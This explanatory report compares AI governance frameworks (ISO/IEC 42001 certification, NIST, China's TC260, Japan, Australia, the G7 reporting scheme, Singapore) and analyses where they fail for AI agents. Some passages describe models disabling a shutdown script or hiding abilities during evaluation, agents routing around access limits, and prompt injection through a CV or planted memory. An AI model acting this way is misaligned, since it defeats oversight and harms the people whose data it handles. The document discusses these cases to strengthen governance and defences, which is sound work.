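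ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, July 2025) adds rules for AI to the general standard for certification bodies. The British standards body BSI explains in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that the document sets specific criteria for staff because this certification market is new.

Each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. The auditor also needs 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. One year with AI is not much for judging whether a company tests its agents properly. ISO partly compensates by requiring the audit team as a whole to understand the technology and the client's line of business. Experience with AI audits is scarce enough that ISO lets prospective team leaders count information security audits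 instead, for up to two years after the year of publication.

To limit conflicts of interest, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, and ISO specifically forbids doing so under the name "inspection" or "assessment". But the client pays for the certification audit, so the certification body still has a commercial reason to keep the client.

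### From scope to surveillance

Certification begins with the *scope*, the part of the organisation and the activities that the management system covers. Suppose the hiring company chooses "development and operation of the recruitment agent". It then sets its policy, assesses the risks and impacts, writes the statement of applicability and runs the management system for some months. It also completes an internal audit and a management review, so that the external auditors have records to examine.

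Before the audit, the company must tell the certification body about any relevant information it cannot show because it is confidential or sensitive. This may include source code and raw data. If the certification body concludes that it cannot audit the management system properly without this information, the audit must wait until the company grants access.

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the documents and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. They might find that the statement of applicability leaves out suppliers even though the agent depends on a rented model. The company would fix this before continuing. In stage 2, the auditors check whether staff follow the documents. According to Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a short guide to the standard, the certification body does this by sampling evidence. The auditors might interview recruiters,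 trace several rejections through the logs and ask to see what the company did about its last incident.

A random sample can miss skipped reviews. If recruiters skipped their review in 5% of rejections, a random sample of 20 rejections would contain no skipped review about 36% of the time (0.95^20). A larger sample would reduce that chance, but even a complete set of approvals would show only that recruiters clicked the button, and not whether they rejected the right people.

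After stage 2, the company corrects any nonconformities, and staff at the certification body review the audit report and decide on the certificate. Dhiman reports that a certificate is typically valid for three years, with a *surveillance audit* every year. If the company received its certificate in March 2027, auditors would return in early 2028 and early 2029, and the company would need a full recertification audit before March 2030. In the meantime, the certification body can suspend the certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope. A model developer may replace its models several times between audits, so for most of the year it has to catch problems through its own monitoring.

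### How a narrow scope can mislead

An organisation chooses the scope of its certificate, and the certificate covers nothing outside it. Suppose the hiring company also sells a program that reads invoices. Its customers want to see a certificate, so it sets the scope as "development and support of the invoice reader". The auditors examine that program and find good records. The company can truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although no auditor has looked at the agent that rejects job applicants.

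Under the standard's definitions, if the management system covers only part of an entity, "organization" means only that part, and "top management" means the people who run it. The head of an invoice division, for example, could sign the AI policy and accept the residual risks, and the company's chief executive would not have to do anything.

ISO limits this freedom somewhat by requiring an organisation to consider its legal obligations and the requirements of interested parties when it sets the scope. An auditor can therefore question a boundary that seems designed to leave out an awkward product. But the organisation also decides which of those parties' requirements its management system will address. A company new to the standard may also have a good reason to choose a narrow scope, such as starting with one product and adding others later.

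People misread suppliers' certificates in a similar way. If the foundation model's developer holds a certificate for the service through which it sells access to the model, that certificate covers how the developer manages the service, but not the instructions, tools and HR data that the hiring company added.

Anyone relying on a certificate should check whether its scope names the product. ISO also requires the certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so a buyer can ask for that version and see which controls the company left out. The company may refuse, since it only has to make its controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". A refusal would be a reason to give the certificate less weight.

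### Does certifying the process tell us anything about the product?

Critics object that ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how an organisation works, not whether its model or agent is safe. ISO's own rules confirm this description. Each certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Certification bodies must carry insurance or an equivalent for damage arising from a client's failure to meet its organisational obligations, which ISO says "is not product liability".

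The objection is stronger for agents, which act as well as advise. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) reviewed 24 research papers, standards and official documents on agents. It found that the ISO and NIST documents define obligations but don't specify where software should check an approval limit, how it should block an unsafe action, or what evidence would later settle a dispute. For example, to provide human oversight of the hiring agent, the company could have a recruiter read a list of rejections every Friday, after the letters have gone out, or it could hold each letter until a recruiter approves it. An auditor might accept either arrangement if the risk assessment supported it, but only holding the letters prevents a wrongful rejection from reaching the applicant.

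The standard's defenders reply that it was never meant to test products. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* presents the standard as a practical way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications", and argues that this makes it useful to any business. A good argument for this approach is that product tests go out of date when the model or its inputs change, whereas a working management system requires the company to notice the change, test again and remove the cause of any failure.

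Koch and Wellbrock also give the defenders some support by arguing that not every requirement belongs in a software check. Software can enforce "a recruiter must approve each rejection" because the rule is clear and the program can check the letter before it goes out. People disagree about what "treat candidates fairly" means in a particular case, so software cannot enforce it in the same way. Someone has to make that judgement and answer for it, and a management system can at least establish who that is.

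The reply justifies having the standard, but not treating the certificate as a mark of a safe product. At best, a certificate is evidence that a company would find and fix a problem within the certified scope. The strength of that evidence depends on whether certified organisations perform better, which researchers have mostly studied using older ISO standards. Product certification could fill part of the gap. ISO (2025) confirms that certification bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 within wider schemes for AI products and services. In such a scheme, an existing management certificate would avoid some duplicate checks, but the product would still need its own assessment.

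A buyer can combine the two kinds of evidence without waiting for such schemes. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (Quintino, Moura and Calegário, 2026) presents a method for choosing language models for software development. A provider's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is one of several criteria for operational maturity, which together make up 15% of the score, but a model that fails a test for prompt injection is disqualified regardless of its score. In the pilot, which compared only two models on 20 scenarios, one model scored 7.13 out of 10 but was disqualified because it followed a planted instruction. The researchers chose the weights themselves and have yet to validate them, but it seems right to give the certificate a modest weight and disqualify any model that fails the test, because a certificate would not have stopped that model from following the planted instruction.

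## How do other governments' frameworks differ, and can one programme serve several?

If the hiring company starts recruiting in Shanghai, Tokyo or Sydney, it will encounter frameworks written by China, Japan or Australia rather than by NIST or ISO. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, also has a reporting scheme, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). None of these four is binding on its own.

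| Framework | Current version | Who it is for | What it expects | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework | 3.0, 14 September 2026 | Those who develop, deploy, operate or use AI | Grade risks, match safeguards to the grade, build in safety at every stage | Not binding, but regulators can use it as a yardstick |
| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business | 1.2, 31 March 2026 | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | Apply ten principles according to role | Not binding |
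| Australia: Guidance for AI Adoption | 1.0, 21 October 2025 | Developers and deployers | Follow six practices | Voluntary |
| G7: Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework | 2.0, 28 May 2026 | Developers, providers and deployers of advanced AI | Answer a questionnaire every year, for publication | Voluntary |

### What the four frameworks expect

Australia's framework is probably the easiest for a small company to use. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) condenses the ten guardrails of an earlier voluntary standard into six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. One edition is for organisations new to AI, and a more detailed one marks the practices that matter most to developers or deployers. The policy library APO hosts the accompanying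 templates, which include a register of AI systems and a screening tool.

Japan's communications and economy ministries published the current version of their AI guidelines for business in March 2026, according to Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026). The ten principles include safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. They also include education, fair competition and innovation, which have no direct counterpart among NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. *Japan's AI Guidelines for Business* (Minoda, 2026) describes nine appendices that explain how to apply the principles, with examples of AI services and governance structures.

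The G7 scheme differs from the others because it centres on disclosure. It is based on an 11-action code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched during its 2023 G7 presidency. The first round of reporting began in February 2025 and produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. Version 2.0 has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. By the day after its launch, more than 50 organisations had promised to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School (OECD, 2026).

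The OECD's questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, includes a question about the controls that organisations apply to agents they develop or deploy. They can tick limits on what the agent can do, human oversight or a way to interrupt it, monitoring, logs of its actions, or "Not currently implemented". For several cybersecurity questions, a company may answer that it has delegated the work by contract to its model or infrastructure provider. It could truthfully give that answer without knowing what the provider does.

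Under its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD publishes each report in full. It checks that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but it does not verify the substance. It can remove an organisation whose conduct contradicts its report. The main check on accuracy is therefore publication, which lets a former employee or a customer compare the answers with what the company does. A buyer should treat a report as a signed statement by the supplier and ask for the evidence behind it.

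China's framework is the most detailed on agents. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the framework, which it drafted under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported its release on 14 September, a year after version 2.0. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) grades risk by where an organisation uses the system, how capable it is and how widely people use it. Separate guidelines cover developing models and deploying, operating and using applications.

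TC260 sorts the risks of agents into four groups. An agent may misuse an identity or permission, plan badly or pursue a goal that an attacker has substituted, call a compromised tool, or store false or sensitive information in its memory. The framework also cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, or hid their abilities during an evaluation. An appendix sets out a risk management framework for agents. Singapore has published a separate document on that subject.

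The Chinese framework is also voluntary, but regulators can measure companies against it, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television (Hangzhou.com.cn, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). An official researcher described an assessment system that combines companies' own evaluations, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators (China National Radio, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

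The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that version 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulation. That now looks right for agents, because in July 2026 China's standards administration approved a plan to write a mandatory national standard on basic safety requirements for agent applications, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a national research centre for industrial control security. A company that builds agents for the Chinese market has good reason to treat version 3.0 as an early indication of what that standard will require.

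### What counts as a risk

The Chinese and Australian frameworks overlap a good deal, as both cover biased results, misuse of data and false or misleading output. The Australian list, as summarised in Bright Law's *Guidance for AI Adoption*, also includes systems that some people or groups cannot access. Most of these problems harm an identifiable person or organisation, such as an applicant whom the hiring agent wrongly rejects.

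TC260 counts those harms too, but adds risks to the state and the social order. It warns that poor training data or an attack could lead a model to produce unlawful information. In China this includes political speech, because the 2023 rules on generative AI services forbid content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity and social stability. TC260 also lists effects on social structures and cultural norms. According to China Daily, TC260 warned in version 2.0 of its framework that AI could upend conventional views on employment, childbirth and education, and so challenge the traditional social order.

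In Australia, the online shop from the refund example would test whether its chat assistant gives customers false information. If it offered the same assistant to the public in China, it would also have to test whether customers could get it to produce forbidden political content. A perfect score on the refund test would not show whether they could. An answer that a Chinese regulator counts as a safety failure might be accurate and harm nobody, so the shop could not just add the failures from both tests into one safety score.

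### How people make crosswalks, and where they mislead

Making a crosswalk means splitting one framework into separate provisions, searching the other for provisions that cover the same ground, and rating each match. Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026) shows these steps unusually openly. Saxton paraphrased each of the NIST framework's 72 subcategories briefly and listed the matching controls from a private framework of his own. He rated 47 subcategories as directly met and 25 as partly met, with high confidence in 62 of the ratings and medium confidence in 10.

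Saxton drafted the table with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed it himself the next day, so the ratings are one person's judgement of how well his own framework covers another. They still help, because a reader can start with the 25 partial matches and look for what is missing. A rating of "met" means that the text of Saxton's framework covers the corresponding text in the other, not that a company has carried out his controls.

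Frameworks can use similar names for risks that require different evidence. Under "supply chain", TC260 describes the risk that foreign countries will use export controls to cut off chips, software and services. A company could respond by showing that it has a second source of computing power. For the value chain risk in NIST's Generative AI Profile, it would instead need records of where its components came from. TC260 covers flaws and backdoors in components under a different heading. Matching the two provisions by name would therefore pair records of component checks with the risk of export controls, which those checks do not reduce.

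The requirements for "human oversight" differ more subtly. In its Hiroshima report, the hiring company can tick a box to indicate that sensitive actions require approval. Under Map 3.5 of the NIST framework, it would also have to assess whether that approval step works, so the approval rule fully answers the Hiroshima item but only part of Map 3.5.

NIST publishes official crosswalks between its own framework and other documents. As Dhiman notes, they include comparisons with international standards, among them ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894. Others cover a Singaporean testing framework and Japan's guidelines. NIST is better placed to make these comparisons than most private publishers, since it prepared the Japanese one with Japan's AI Safety Institute, but the crosswalks can still go out of date. The Japanese one was made in 2024, when the guidelines were at version 1.0. An early NIST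 crosswalk uses the Commission's original proposal for the EU AI Act, which legislators later changed. A company should therefore check which edition of each document a crosswalk covers before relying on it.

### One taxonomy for ISO, NIST and the AI Act

In an August 2026 paper, Dhiman tries to reconcile ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act without treating them as interchangeable. Dhiman extracted principles, roles, ideas of risk, controls and evidence requirements from the official texts and earlier comparisons, then looked for matches and differences.

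The first is a set of five layers for comparing the instruments: their purpose, what they govern, how they understand risk, which controls they contain, and what evidence they produce. The second is a list of eight domains in which a company does the actual work:

- accountability and organisational governance
- risk and impact assessment
- data governance and quality
- transparency, documentation and records
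- human oversight and autonomy
- robustness, accuracy and security
- monitoring over the system's life
- suppliers, third parties and general-purpose models

Each control in a domain links to the provisions it comes from and to the evidence for it. If legislators postpone a deadline, as the EU did for its high-risk requirements in 2026, the company can change that one entry and leave the rest of its programme alone.

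Dhiman found that the AI Act, the NIST framework and the ISO management system standard all treat governance as continuous work over a system's life, with risk management at its centre. All three also call for documentation and human oversight, and pay growing attention to suppliers. They differ in legal status, what they govern, how they define risk and how they are enforced. Dhiman leaves these differences in place. In one example, a bank uses AI to score applicants for credit. The AI Act lists that use as high-risk, so the bank records the system as high-risk even if its own measurements under the NIST framework show little remaining risk. It keeps both results, along with the assessment from its ISO management system.

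The paper's best idea is to keep the results separate, because averaging a legal category with a measured error rate would be meaningless. The matches between provisions are less reliable. For human oversight, Dhiman pairs the AI Act's human oversight article with NIST's Govern function and with "human-AI configuration", which the Generative AI Profile lists as a risk, not an oversight measure. Map 3.5 would be a closer match. Dhiman worked alone and has not tested the taxonomy in a company, so the claim that it saves work is plausible but unmeasured. Dhiman also concedes that all three instruments cover agents only partially.

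### Which records a company can reuse

One programme can serve several frameworks if the company keeps facts about its system separate from its judgements about them, because only the judgements depend on each framework's definitions and limits.

| Record | What the company can reuse | What it must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Purpose, owner, model version, data sources and suppliers | The system's risk category and the company's role under each framework |
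| Impact assessment | Who the system affects, how, and what the company has done about it | Harms that only some frameworks count, such as effects on social stability |
| Test report | Test data, method, model version and results | The comparison with each limit, and tests for other languages, uses or risks |
| Log of the agent's actions | The whole log, if it is complete | Any summary or format that a particular authority wants |
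| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Evidence of how the company manages AI within the certified scope | Any assessment of the product itself |

The inventory is the easiest part to reuse. The company can start with the Australian register template, then add the foundation model's version, as NIST suggests, and a column for each framework's classification. It can fill in much of the Hiroshima questionnaire from the same records. The OECD provides boxes for organisations that use ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework, but organisations that tick one still have to answer the other questions.

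Test reports need more care because a result from one country may not hold in another. Suppose the hiring company tests its agent on 1,000 English applications and finds that it wrongly rejects 3% of suitable candidates. The company can use that figure in its NIST records, its ISO audit and its Hiroshima report, but not as evidence that the agent works in Tokyo, where applications are in Japanese and often include a photograph and a date of birth. It needs a new test there, even though Japan's guidelines and the NIST framework both call for fairness and a crosswalk would probably show a match.

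## Which assumptions in the frameworks fail for AI agents?

The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 date from 2023, when an AI system usually produced a score, a label or some text, and a person decided what to do with it. An agent acts on its own output, which undermines several assumptions behind the documents or behind the way companies usually apply them.

In a Federal Register notice (2026), NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents, with comments due by 9 March. Wallsten and Lam (2026) count more than 80 substantive replies in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest for the Technology Policy Institute. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by NIST staff (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that agents pose new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting.

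### A purpose that someone can describe in advance

Under Map 1.1 of the NIST framework, an organisation documents a system's intended purposes and the settings it will run in. The hiring company can write in one sentence that its agent ranks applicants and sends them letters, but this leaves out the steps because the agent chooses them as it runs.

Anthropic (2026), which develops foundation models and agents, gave NIST hypothetical examples of agents that pursue the stated goal by a route nobody intended. One agent has no access to email but finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another has no access to the HR system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. Similarly, the hiring agent could estimate age from graduation years even if the company withheld dates of birth.

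Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the EU AI Act's reliance on an "intended purpose" fails because the original developer cannot foresee an agent's intermediate actions. This goes too far because, as they point out elsewhere in the paper, the tools a company grants an agent limit what it can do. The company using the hiring agent can't list every step, but it can list every tool, the records each tool can read and the addresses it can send mail to. With that list attached, Map 1.1 covers the hiring agent reasonably well. It works less well for a general office assistant, which needs broad access because staff may ask it for almost anything.

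### A person who reads the output first

Under Map 2.2, an organisation documents how people may use and oversee a system's output. This suits a ranking that a recruiter reads, but when an agent sends a rejection letter itself, staff who read the letter afterwards are too late to stop it from reaching the applicant.

An appendix to the NIST framework says that arrangements between people and AI can range from "fully autonomous to fully manual", and Map 3.5 calls for a defined process of human oversight. But the framework doesn't provide a way to decide which actions need that oversight. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes the same criticism of the AI Act, which does not specify where in a 30-step plan a person must step in.

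Requiring approval for every step is a poor solution. Anthropic warns that when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session, people get used to clicking "approve" and the control stops working. In its own coding product, experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic concludes that experienced users oversee the agent differently rather than less. That may be true of programming, where a user can usually undo a bad edit, but interrupting the hiring agent doesn't recall a letter it has already sent.

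Several companies, including ServiceNow and Docusign, instead told NIST that oversight should increase with the stakes. Docusign, for example, warned against renewing a $1 million contract with no human checkpoint. The hiring company could likewise let the agent send interview invitations freely but have a recruiter review rejections before they are sent.

### How reliable an unattended agent must be

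An agent's reliability matters more when nobody checks its actions beforehand. *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by five Princeton University researchers, distinguishes *augmentation*, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from *automation*, where the output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

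The researchers argue that autonomous operation in critical infrastructure, or wherever failure could be catastrophic, will probably require a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%. Over 100,000 tasks, that means between 100 failures and one, compared with 10,000 at a 90% success rate. Long tasks make the target harder to reach. An agent that completes each of 30 steps correctly 99.9% of the time will complete the whole task only about 97% of the time, assuming errors are independent and any error spoils the result.

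To measure reliability, the researchers evaluated 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. They looked at four properties:

- *consistency*: whether the agent does the same thing when the task is the same
- *robustness*: whether it copes with reworded requests, changed data formats and faulty tools
- *predictability*: whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail
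- *safety*: how often it breaks set limits, and how bad the consequences are

The analysis found that no agent came close to 99.9%. The models it covered were released between early 2024 and late 2025, so this result is weak evidence about the best agents today. The comparison over time is more useful. Accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, and larger models were sometimes less consistent. A company cannot assume that a model with a better benchmark score will be more reliable in its agent.

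Two models can also get the same accuracy score on a single test run but present very different problems. If a model always fails on applications with foreign qualifications, the hiring company can send those to a recruiter, but if it fails on different applications each time, the company cannot tell which ones to send.

The NIST framework can accommodate all this. Measure 2.5 calls for a demonstration that the system is valid and reliable, which a company could provide with repeated runs. The Princeton study shows that testers can measure how agents' paths vary, which counts against Osmond and Jego's argument that NIST's approach to testing fails for agents because of this variation. But a company could also satisfy a loose reading of Measure 2.5 with only one run per task.

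### A system that stays the same between assessments

*AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposal for governing agents, describes a "static guardrail problem" in which people assume that a system's behaviour will stay acceptable once an organisation has certified it as responsible. This criticism is fair to one-off approvals but less so to NIST, which calls for monitoring systems in operation (Measure 2.4) and pre-trained models specifically (Manage 3.2).

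Monitoring an agent is harder because more of it can change. The developer may update the model. The operator of a remotely hosted tool can alter the tool after the company has approved it, and Anthropic notes that the agent cannot detect this. Many agents also store notes from earlier tasks. If the hiring agent records that applicants from a certain town tend to turn down offers, it may rank people from that town lower for months, even if the pattern was a coincidence. An attacker can exploit the same mechanism by planting a false statement in a document the agent reads, which the agent may store and act on long after any check on incoming documents.

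*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) recommends a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or context of use change. This works for changes the company makes or hears about, but not for a tool that someone else alters without telling it, or for a memory that changes with every application. The company can reduce the problem by running tools on its own machines at a fixed version and by clearing the agent's memory after each recruitment round, although clearing the memory would delete useful notes as well as harmful ones.

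### One organisation that can inspect the whole system

The hiring company can inspect its own instructions, tools and logs, but not the model, which it rents from a developer. NIST's framework warns that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk, and that the developer's measures may not match those of the organisation using the system. Yet several of the framework's subcategories depend on information that the developer may not share.

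| What the hiring company may be unable to learn | Where the NIST framework needs it | What the company can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Which data the developer used for training | Map 4.1, on the legal risks of components, including third-party data | Ask for contractual assurances |
| How the developer tested the model, and where it failed | Measure 2.5, on reliability and the limits of test results | Test the complete agent on its own kind of applications |
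| Why the model ranked one person above another | Measure 2.9, on explaining and validating the model | Test how rankings change when it alters one detail of a CV |
| Whether the developer has changed the model or the filters around it | Manage 3.2, on monitoring pre-trained models | Fix the version where possible and repeat a standard test |

These substitutes vary in quality. Testing the complete agent may provide better evidence than the developer's results, because it includes the company's own tools and data. A contractual assurance about training data gives the company legal recourse if the assurance is false, but it doesn't show what the model learned.

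Where no substitute exists, the company can record the gap under Measure 1.1, which covers risks that a company cannot measure. Reading the framework this broadly lets the company follow it honestly, but a company could also complete the paperwork while knowing very little about the model its agent depends on.

The developer lacks information too, because it cannot know whether a request to delete a file involves a draft or the only copy of a contract, or whether a particular letter will cost someone a job. Anthropic says this limits what model training can achieve, because an action's seriousness often depends on where the customer has deployed the agent.

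Anthropic advises deployers to pay more attention to the software that runs the agent and the environment around it, since these determine how much damage a fooled model can do. The advice is sound, because a fooled model cannot leak HR records if the surrounding software has no way to send them out. It also suits Anthropic, which sells models, because it directs scrutiny towards the parts its customers build.

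Better tests would narrow the gap. According to Anthropic, existing security benchmarks tend to test models in isolation, with synthetic attacks and in settings unlike real deployments. Regulated companies therefore have no standard way to assess how serious prompt injection would be in their own use, and cannot make an informed decision to accept the risk.

### A line between data and instructions

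Conventional software can keep commands separate from the data it processes. If an applicant types "delete all records" into the name field of a well-built form, the program stores those words as a name. A language model, by contrast, receives the company's instructions and the applicant's CV as text in the same input. Anthropic says an agent has no reliable way to distinguish legitimate tool output from instructions hidden in that output.

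Prompt injection is more dangerous with agents because they can act on the injected instructions. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV to email the other applicants' files to an outside address, and the hiring agent might follow it. Access rules for the application portal would not prevent this, since applicants are entitled to upload CVs.

According to Wallsten and Lam, the consensus in the comments was that this kind of attack is the top threat. Two respondents, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited attacks that adapted to a model's defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Training a model to refuse also protects only partially. Koch and Wellbrock cite research showing that a model's refusals in text do not reliably carry over to its tool calls.

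Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others therefore want at least one layer of conventional, rule-based enforcement outside the model. For the hiring agent, this could be a mail program that sends letters only to the applicant's address on file and never attaches HR records. A planted instruction could still distort the ranking, but it could not make that program send the files elsewhere.

Measure 2.7 of the NIST framework, on security and resilience, is broad enough to include tests for prompt injection. But it does not name the attack or define a good result, so a company that knows only conventional security could overlook prompt injection. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents, which may help.

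### Permissions, and records that do not show who acted

Most business software decides what a user may do by checking the user's account, and then logs the account's name. This works as long as one person uses each account, but that assumption fails when AI agents use accounts too.

Suppose a recruiter called Ana asks the hiring agent to verify the qualifications of twelve applicants. The agent uses Ana's login and shares it with a second agent, run by a background-check firm, which does part of the job. The second agent opens 300 HR records at 2.14 p.m., and the database log lists them under Ana's name. An investigator cannot tell from the log whether Ana, the hiring agent or the second agent opened the records, or whether a sentence in somebody's CV caused it.

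Giving the hiring agent its own account solves only part of this problem. The log would then record the agent but not the person who made the request. The account would also need enough access to serve every recruiter, so a junior recruiter might use the agent to get records she couldn't open in the database herself.

A better arrangement gives each agent its own identity and a temporary permission for one task. The second agent could open only the twelve relevant records, and its permission would expire when it finished. The log would list Ana, both agents and the task. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes recording an agent's goals, permissions and settings at the start, then its tool use and every human approval or override. The paper illustrates the idea with an email agent but does not evaluate it in practice.

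Companies cannot yet buy all of this. Anthropic describes permissions between agents as a significant unsolved problem, including which permissions a second agent should inherit from the first and whether it may pass the first agent's credentials to a third. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online login, told NIST that agents need more fine-grained responses from access systems than those systems can yet provide. Many commenters regard NIST's existing identity guidelines as a foundation, but an incomplete one for agents.

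Several companies that commented are promoting their own identity systems, and Wallsten and Lam warn that whichever design NIST adopts could give its owner a lasting commercial advantage.

The general frameworks call for assigned responsibilities and, in ISO's case, event logs. A company can meet both requirements with the log that lists Ana as responsible.

### Incidents in which nobody breaks in

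Anthropic objects mainly to the definition of a cybersecurity incident, which NIST takes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA). The definition centres on events that, "without lawful authority", endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, so it may not cover an agent's misuse of access it legitimately holds. In the salary example, the agent read only documents it had permission to read. According to Wallsten and Lam, Microsoft also argued that FISMA and NIST's incident guidance do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

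Anthropic finds a gap across NIST's publications in how they address harm that no person intended. All seven examples in the incident response guidance begin with "an attacker". NIST's guide to misuse covers deliberate misuse and excludes accidents. A draft of the Generative AI Profile listed misaligned goals as a risk, but the final version dropped the wording.

The complaint is persuasive about the guidance but somewhat overstated about the law. FISMA's definition of an incident also includes violations of security and acceptable use policies, whether or not anyone lacked authority. If the hiring company's policy forbids working out salaries from other documents, the agent's behaviour could qualify. However, the company would have to foresee the behaviour to forbid it.

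US agencies have since filled part of the gap. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies may be implicit, so the calendar message would probably count. Another of Anthropic's examples is less clear, because the user did instruct the agent to delete emails. The user asks it to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the messages that fit both descriptions, and the agent deletes everything that fits either.

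The document is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it says deployers may use it too. A company with an ordinary business agent should therefore write its own definition of an incident. For the hiring company, that could include any letter sent without a required approval, even if nobody attacked the system.

### Do the general frameworks already cover agents?

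*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that organisations can adapt the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 to agents, and that separate schemes would create isolated or duplicate controls. Extending existing documents was also the most common position in the comments to NIST, and its supporters included Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi.

The NIST text supports this view because it sets outcomes. Measure 3.1 covers unanticipated and emergent risks, Manage 2.3 covers responses to previously unknown risks, and Manage 4.1 includes plans for override, incident response and change management. Anthropic also warns against fixing particular designs while developers are still experimenting, and ACT, a trade association for app developers, warns that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones.

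However, most of those who want to keep the existing frameworks also want NIST to add profiles or *overlays*, which adapt controls from an existing security catalogue to one kind of system. They agree with the critics that the general text is not enough on its own, and disagree mainly about whether the additions belong in a new framework.

Specifying outcomes works well where one company can decide the matter alone. A general instruction is enough to make the hiring company choose which letters need approval, which tools the agent gets and who switches it off. It is a poor way to get separate organisations to adopt the same answer. If the hiring company and the background-check firm each design their own way to identify agents, both may satisfy the NIST framework, but the log may still contain only Ana's name.

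## What guidance has been written specifically for AI agents?

Singapore's government has published what is probably the most complete guide to deploying agents. NIST has more projects on the subject, but most of its documents are drafts, plans or reports of discussions. A company that needs practical instructions today will find more in Singapore's guide, even if it does no business there.

### Singapore's framework

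Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, 1.5, came out on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it again on 5 June.

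Singapore's framework covers agents that an organisation builds and agents it buys. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

IMDA divides the guidance into four dimensions: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

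### How Singapore limits what an agent may do

IMDA distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, what it can do with its tools and permissions, from its *autonomy*, how freely it chooses its steps. A company can reduce either one. If the hiring company takes away the mail tool, the agent cannot send letters, however freely it plans. If the company keeps the tool but makes the agent follow a written procedure, the agent could still do as much damage, but it is less likely to do something unexpected.

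Some tasks do not suit an agent. To identify them, a company considers how much harm an error could do and how likely errors are. The harm depends on factors such as whether the agent can access sensitive data or change records, and whether someone can undo its actions. Errors become more likely with greater autonomy, more complex tasks and more exposure to untrusted material. The hiring agent is risky on most of these factors because it reads personal data, takes in CVs from strangers and sends letters that nobody can recall. IMDA gives no weights or cut-off, so the company must decide for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

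Dayos, a software company, scored each type of internal IT request its agent receives on the severity of a mistake, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The OCC, a US bank regulator, also has tiers for agents.

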